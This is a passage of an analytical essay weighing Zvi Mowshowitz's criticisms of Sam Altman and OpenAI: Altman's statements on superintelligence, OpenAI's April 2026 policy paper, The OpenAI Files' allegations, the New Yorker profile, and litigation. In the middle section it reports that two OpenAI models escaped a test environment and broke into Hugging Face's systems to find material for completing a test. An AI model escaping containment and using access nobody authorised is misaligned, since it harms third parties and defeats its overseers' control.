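More charitably, Altman may have been naming the most likely disappointment rather than the worst disaster. He had often said that AI would change things less than people expected. He said this about artificial general intelligence at Davos, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming*. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* reports that he again predicted at a later conference that it would "matter much less" than people thought.

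But both of those remarks were about AI at roughly human level. At the later conference he added that many of the safety concerns don't arise at that level, and that it is a long way from there to superintelligence. His remark to his brother was about superintelligence, so the charitable reading is possible but strained.

To show that Altman lied, Mowshowitz would need evidence of what Altman believed in June 2025. The old quotations show what he believed earlier, and he may have changed his mind. In July, Altman told the comedian Theo Von that no one knows what happens next. In *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, Mowshowitz agreed and begged him to take his own statements seriously. If no one knows what happens next, no one can rule out something worse than disappointment. The June remark was misleading about the risks, but the evidence doesn't establish that Altman deliberately lied.

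Mowshowitz's broader explanation is that Altman talked up the dangers when this helped OpenAI and now finds it useful to play them down. He concedes that Altman may have stayed candid for longer than was good for the business.

### OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026

Ten months after the essay, OpenAI published some of the policy ideas Yglesias had asked for in a paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Altman told Axios in *OpenAI's warning* that the company felt a sense of urgency and wanted serious debate. The paper's economic proposals included a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains and companies, and shorter working hours. OpenAI also listed "loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems" as a risk. Its safety proposals were audits, incident reporting, international sharing of information about risks, and plans for containing dangerous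 AI after its release.

Mowshowitz called the paper "a PR stunt". He thought it treated superintelligence like the car or the internet and ignored the fact that companies were creating minds more capable than people. He overstated his case, because the paper included containment plans, which make sense only if an AI might escape control. When he reached those plans he wrote, "Okay, now we're starting to have a conversation", then asked how OpenAI expected to contain such a system. He also welcomed the proposals on incident reporting and sharing information.

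Mowshowitz's doubts about OpenAI's sincerity are harder to dismiss. Critics he quotes said that the company's leadership was funding a political campaign against AI regulation while the company published a paper proposing guardrails. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the paper, replied that researchers had suggested many of the ideas. He thought scepticism was reasonable and accepted that the proposals were "just words" at that stage. Mowshowitz said he would believe OpenAI meant it if the company spent serious money and political capital on the proposals.

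### What has Altman said since the break-in?

Altman ended his essay with "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." Mowshowitz read this as Altman telling people not to worry and not to regulate him. Altman phrased it as a wish, so it is unfair to treat it as a forecast, although the following year was eventful.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. The incident looks much more like what Altman warned about in 2015 than like a social media feed. The models did harm while pursuing another goal, using means that nobody had authorised, although the damage was far smaller than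 the catastrophe he had described.

Days later Altman said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Fortune (2026) quoted Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, who even after the break-in doubted that the singularity had arrived. OpenAI said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do.

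Altman sounded more cautious by September, though not consistently. Early that month he told Axios, "It has all gone quite well so far" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published on 15 September, he called the break-in OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with what they intend. By then OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Altman also wanted common standards for AI companies and cooperation on safety between the United States and China.

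A safety case is a better answer to Mowshowitz than anything in the essay, because it gives the company a reason to stop when it hasn't solved the problem. But a safety case only tests whether a solution works, so the company still has to find one. In October, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) summarised Altman as saying that keeping superhuman models inside a secure test environment was still an unsolved problem.

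At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman applied the idea to recursive self-improvement. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him saying that his confidence that the full self-improvement loop could be started without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", so he thought "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go. He described himself as a natural accelerationist who found this conclusion hard to accept.

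Altman also changed his priorities. In the essay, the step after alignment was to give everyone access, but on the podcast he said that limits seemed more important than making sure everybody gets to use the models before companies use them for automated research. In a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he also rejects a future in which people give up their freedom and their ability to shape events in return for material comfort. This concern is close to Mowshowitz's worry about gradual disempowerment.

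Altman has conceded that a gentle outcome depends on deliberate restraint and that people may lose control without it, but not Mowshowitz's stronger claim that things go badly by default. Someone could lack high confidence that "nothing goes wrong" and still think disaster quite unlikely, and Altman gave no probability. He also expects the limits to be temporary, because he thinks people will get smarter.

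It is unclear who would impose the limits. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to impose them, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need shared limits*, describes an agreement among AI companies. A voluntary agreement would be easier to reach, but any company that thought it was losing could leave. Altman still wants to build superintelligence, and he has not said what would make him stop if his competitors refused to.

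## What do The OpenAI Files allege, and how well do the claims Mowshowitz passed on hold up?

Most of the claims that Mowshowitz passed on have a real basis, but several appear in his post without their original qualifications. The threats to departing employees' equity are well documented, but the claim that all three companies Altman has led tried to force him out goes well beyond the evidence.

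### Who made the Files, and from what?

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year when the Files came out. Field's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* describes an interactive site of more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words, with charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments, which Field calls the two groups' best guess. According to the press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the Files draw on over 200 sources, including lawsuits, company disclosures, open letters and testimony from dozens of former employees. Much of this had already appeared in the press.

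*The OpenAI Files* cover four areas:

- **Restructuring:** OpenAI planned to lift the profit caps and weaken the nonprofit's control.
- **The chief executive's integrity:** former colleagues describe Altman as misleading and manipulative.
- **Transparency and safety:** OpenAI silenced departing staff, broke safety commitments and put product launches first.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Altman has money in companies that do business with OpenAI, and some of the directors deciding on the restructuring might have gained from it.

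Johnston and his colleagues wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first, vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and accept stronger oversight. OpenAI dropped the caps four months later.

Johnston told Field that the site was an archive and that readers should draw their own conclusions. In the press release, which is less neutral, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accuses Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members" and says OpenAI is putting lives at risk. The Files make a one-sided case against OpenAI, though mostly from material that anyone can check. The two groups say they took no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan.

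### How did the claims reach Mowshowitz's post?

Mowshowitz, who found little in the Files to change his view of OpenAI, passed on claims that had already been relayed several times. A reporter or former employee made a claim public, Johnston's team put it on the site, Claude picked it out, Wiblin posted it, and Mowshowitz copied the thread. Each step favoured the most striking claims. Claude was a slightly awkward choice because its maker's founders are among Altman's accusers, but anyone can compare the list with the site. Wiblin also seems to have posted in a hurry, since his list has two items numbered five and none numbered eight.

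Mowshowitz chose to skip the restructuring, where the evidence is firmest. The Files can show that OpenAI's plan changed, without judging Altman's character, by setting the company's 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of investors' returns beside its 2024 plan to balance the two. Opponents of the restructuring could also quote Altman. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces his 2017 explanation that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

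### Did Altman falsely call himself chairman of Y Combinator?

Wiblin's first item is that for years Altman listed himself as chairman of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Wiblin calls this "a total fabrication (?!)".

The *New Yorker* profile, as quoted by the technology blogger John Gruber in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), gives a fuller history. In May 2019 a post on Y Combinator's website announced that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC." A few months later the post said instead that he had stepped away from any formal position, and after that the phrase disappeared. Yet he still had the title in a March 2021 SEC filing to raise up to $1 billion for AltC Acquisition, a shell company he had formed with the financier Michael Klein. Renaissance Capital's report on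 the filing (2021) described him as "Chairman and former President of Y Combinator".

The wrong title is documented, but whether Altman lied about it is unresolved. He says he didn't know about the filing until much later. That is possible, since lawyers usually draft such documents, but it would mean he had not checked his own biography. "Total fabrication" seems too strong, because Y Combinator's website had announced the title, though The OpenAI Files say Altman published the announcement before the firm's partners had agreed to it.

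Why he left is also disputed. The profile says several partners complained about Altman to Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, and that Graham later told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". It also says Graham was clear in private that Altman had to go because the partners mistrusted him.

Graham denies this. In 2024 he wrote that his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, had told Altman to choose between the two jobs once he was going to run OpenAI's for-profit company, and that they would have been happy if he had chosen Y Combinator. After the profile appeared, Graham again denied having removed Altman over the partners' distrust. He also gave a different account of the remark about lying. In his account, Altman had told him that all the partners were happy, and when one of them said otherwise, Graham replied that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

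Mowshowitz answered in April 2026 that Graham had misdescribed the profile and that his denial "fails to contradict it". This is half right. Graham told the magazine that he had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", so he may have pushed Altman to leave without formally removing him. But Graham also denies that distrust was the reason, which does contradict the profile.

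Gruber noticed that Graham had not said Altman was honest, which would have been a simple way to help Altman. A month later, Gruber (2026) discussed Graham's role again in connection with Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI. The stake gives Graham a reason to protect Altman's reputation, but it doesn't show that Graham's account is false. The reason for Altman's departure remains disputed.

### Did all three companies try to force him out?

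The claim that all three companies Altman has led "have tried to force him out for misbehavior" comes from some "fun facts" that Mowshowitz included just before Wiblin's list.

The claim is true of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in 2023. Graham denies it about Y Combinator. For Loopt, Altman's first start-up, Wiblin's own list records only that senior employees twice tried to get the board to fire him over what they called "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Such requests are a bad sign about a chief executive, but the board didn't fire him. It would be fairer to say that people at all three companies made serious complaints about his conduct, and one board dismissed him. That is still an unusual record, so the fairer wording would have weakened Mowshowitz's point only slightly.

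### Could the profit cap have reached $100 trillion?

According to Wiblin's list, OpenAI quietly changed its profit cap so that it rises by 20 per cent a year, and at that rate the cap would exceed $100 trillion in 40 years. In 2023, The Economist had reported the annual rise.

A cap that grows by 20 per cent a year for 40 years ends up about 1,470 times larger (1.2^40), so it would have to start near $68 billion to reach $100 trillion. The list doesn't give a starting figure, but OpenAI capped each investor's returns at a multiple of what they had put in. At the original limit of 100 times, an investment of $680 million would have a cap of $68 billion, so the claim is arithmetically plausible.

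The 40-year figure is not very informative, though. After ten years, the same cap would be about $420 billion, which would still leave a great deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI earned trillions in the 2030s. The change mattered most if success came slowly. Investors could reasonably argue that a fixed cap penalises them for waiting, but 20 per cent a year is generous compensation. The cap would double roughly every four years, so it might never take effect if profits grew more slowly than that.

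The increase has been reported, but the list cites no contract that documents it. Wiblin's more serious charge, that OpenAI kept taking credit for its capped-profit structure without mentioning the change, is unresolved.

### Did Altman have equity in OpenAI?

In May 2023 Altman told Senator John Kennedy, "I have no equity in OpenAI", and said he did the job because he loved it. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* quotes the exchange. But according to Wiblin's list, he held indirect stakes through funds run by the venture capital firm Sequoia and by Y Combinator. Altman has since acknowledged a very small interest through an old Y Combinator fund.

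Altman's indirect interest is therefore documented. His answer was accurate if "equity" meant shares in his own name, but incomplete for a senator who wanted to know whether Altman stood to gain. A small stake in a fund that owns a small stake in OpenAI probably wouldn't affect his decisions much.

The list also includes rumours that the restructuring might give Altman 7 per cent of the company, worth about $20 billion. That is consistent with the $300 billion valuation in the Files, 7 per cent of which is $21 billion. Altman had told staff in 2024 that talk of a giant stake was untrue. In August 2026 a Fortune headline still put his wealth at $3.3 billion "without OpenAI equity", so the rumour had apparently not come true.

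Altman can still have conflicts of interest even though he owns no shares in OpenAI, and owning none may make some of them worse. According to the list, he owned 7.5 per cent of Reddit, and his wealth rose by $50 million when Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI. He had also invested in the chip company Rain AI, and OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from it. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier he had invested in, Altman could gain without the loss that an executive with a large stake in OpenAI would bear.

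### How did OpenAI treat people who left?

The claim about exit agreements is the best documented of the six. In May 2024 a Vox reporter who had seen one of the agreements wrote that it forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

People inside OpenAI accept that this was wrong. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, called it the company's most significant crisis so far in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Achiam said colleagues had recognised and corrected the mistake. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI acted quickly to correct it once Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, made it public.

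Altman said he had been unaware of the threat to people's equity, but according to Wiblin's list, Vox found his signature on documents from April 2023 that authorised it. The signature shows that he had the chance to know about the terms and was responsible for them. It doesn't prove that he read them, but not having read them would be a weak defence for a chief executive.

The claim about Leopold Aschenbrenner is weaker. The list says OpenAI fired him "explicitly because he shared security concerns with the board", but this is Aschenbrenner's own account of a private conversation, which the list presents as fact. He has said OpenAI told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had shared with directors. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal, and had accused him of leaking information. No public document settles the dispute.

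### Why did OpenAI subpoena the Files' author?

In October 2025 Johnston said OpenAI had sent someone to his door in Oklahoma with a subpoena and had served an identical one on the Midas Project. OpenAI issued both subpoenas in the lawsuit Musk had brought against it. Johnston said he would happily have told the company that Musk did not fund him. OpenAI instead demanded, among other things, all his documents about its governance and all the Midas Project's funding sources. He said this meant, in practice, listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

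Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said several groups, some newly formed, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He said broad wording was standard because lawyers on both sides negotiate it down.

Mowshowitz replied that opposing the restructuring was no evidence of a link to Musk, since people who worried about AI safety had their own reasons to oppose it. He accepted that subpoenas are routine and that OpenAI could fairly ask Encode, one of the other groups, about donations from Musk, but he objected to the scope. He also allowed that aggressive lawyers might have overreached without much supervision, but thought Kwon had lost this excuse by defending the result.

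Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, made the best argument against Kwon. Encode had at least filed a brief in Musk's case, while the Midas Project and two other groups that received subpoenas had not, but all four had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them, so he was not neutral, but his point is easy to check. Kwon's explanation would justify asking Johnston whether Musk had paid him, but not asking for everything he had on OpenAI's governance.

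Achiam also criticised his employer, saying OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking out. This gave OpenAI's critics a new example of the conduct the Files describe, though it doesn't make the Files more accurate.

### What did the New Yorker add?

Much of Wiblin's list depends on what colleagues reportedly said about Altman in 2023. Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, improved this evidence by reading the memos Sutskever had sent to fellow directors. One memo has a list that begins "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", and the first item is "Lying". The memos allege that Altman misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about safety procedures.

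The reporters spoke to more than a hundred people and interviewed Altman more than a dozen times. Dario Amodei said that during OpenAI's 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, he found a clause letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with another company, which undercut OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence and help it instead. By his account, Altman denied that the clause existed even after Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

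The profile also supports the Files' complaint about broken safety commitments. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Four people who worked on or with the team said it got between 1 and 2 per cent. Researchers believed the better hardware went to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

People on a call after Altman's dismissal said that when directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." One director took the remark to mean that he lied and would not stop. Altman told the reporters he doesn't recall the exchange, and suggested he might have meant that he tries to unify people. He blamed much of the criticism of him on having been too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career.

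Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said he did not see Altman as especially Machiavellian and thought Altman was facing up to the consequences of pleasing people. Several of the main accusers, including Amodei, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, later started competing companies. But Sutskever wrote his memos while still OpenAI's chief scientist, so a later rivalry can't explain them. The similar conclusions reached by so many senior colleagues are better evidence than any one of the stories.

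Mowshowitz thought the profile was mostly fair, though he placed it in "the 'make it look suspicious' school" of journalism. He said the reporters could have cut some incidents and framed others less as a gotcha. He was less careful himself when he repeated their statement that Altman didn't remember the argument over the Microsoft clause, writing instead that Altman "claims" not to remember.

### What came out in court and in Congress?

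Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). A ruling on those demands could not settle most of the claims on Wiblin's list, but the litigation produced useful evidence. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified in a deposition that she had earlier worried about the deference shown to him by Bret Taylor, who later helped oversee the review of Altman's conduct. The exhibits catalogued by The Verge (2026) include a June 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement" of their proposed laboratory.

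Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI of nearly $30 billion, holdings in two start-ups that Altman had backed, and a share of Altman's family fund. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited these ties in a letter to Altman on 8 May. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote that the committee was investigating whether executives used money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they had invested in.

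Comer's main example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. According to press reports cited in the letter, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Buying a small stake at that price would have added about $29 billion to Helion's value on paper, and Altman would have shared in the gain. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided the Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

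Comer relied on press reports and did not accuse Altman of breaking any law. He requested, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's board had set up to review such conflicts, along with the committee's records and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Unlike the Files' charts of Altman's investments, those records would show whether anyone independent of him had examined the Helion proposal.
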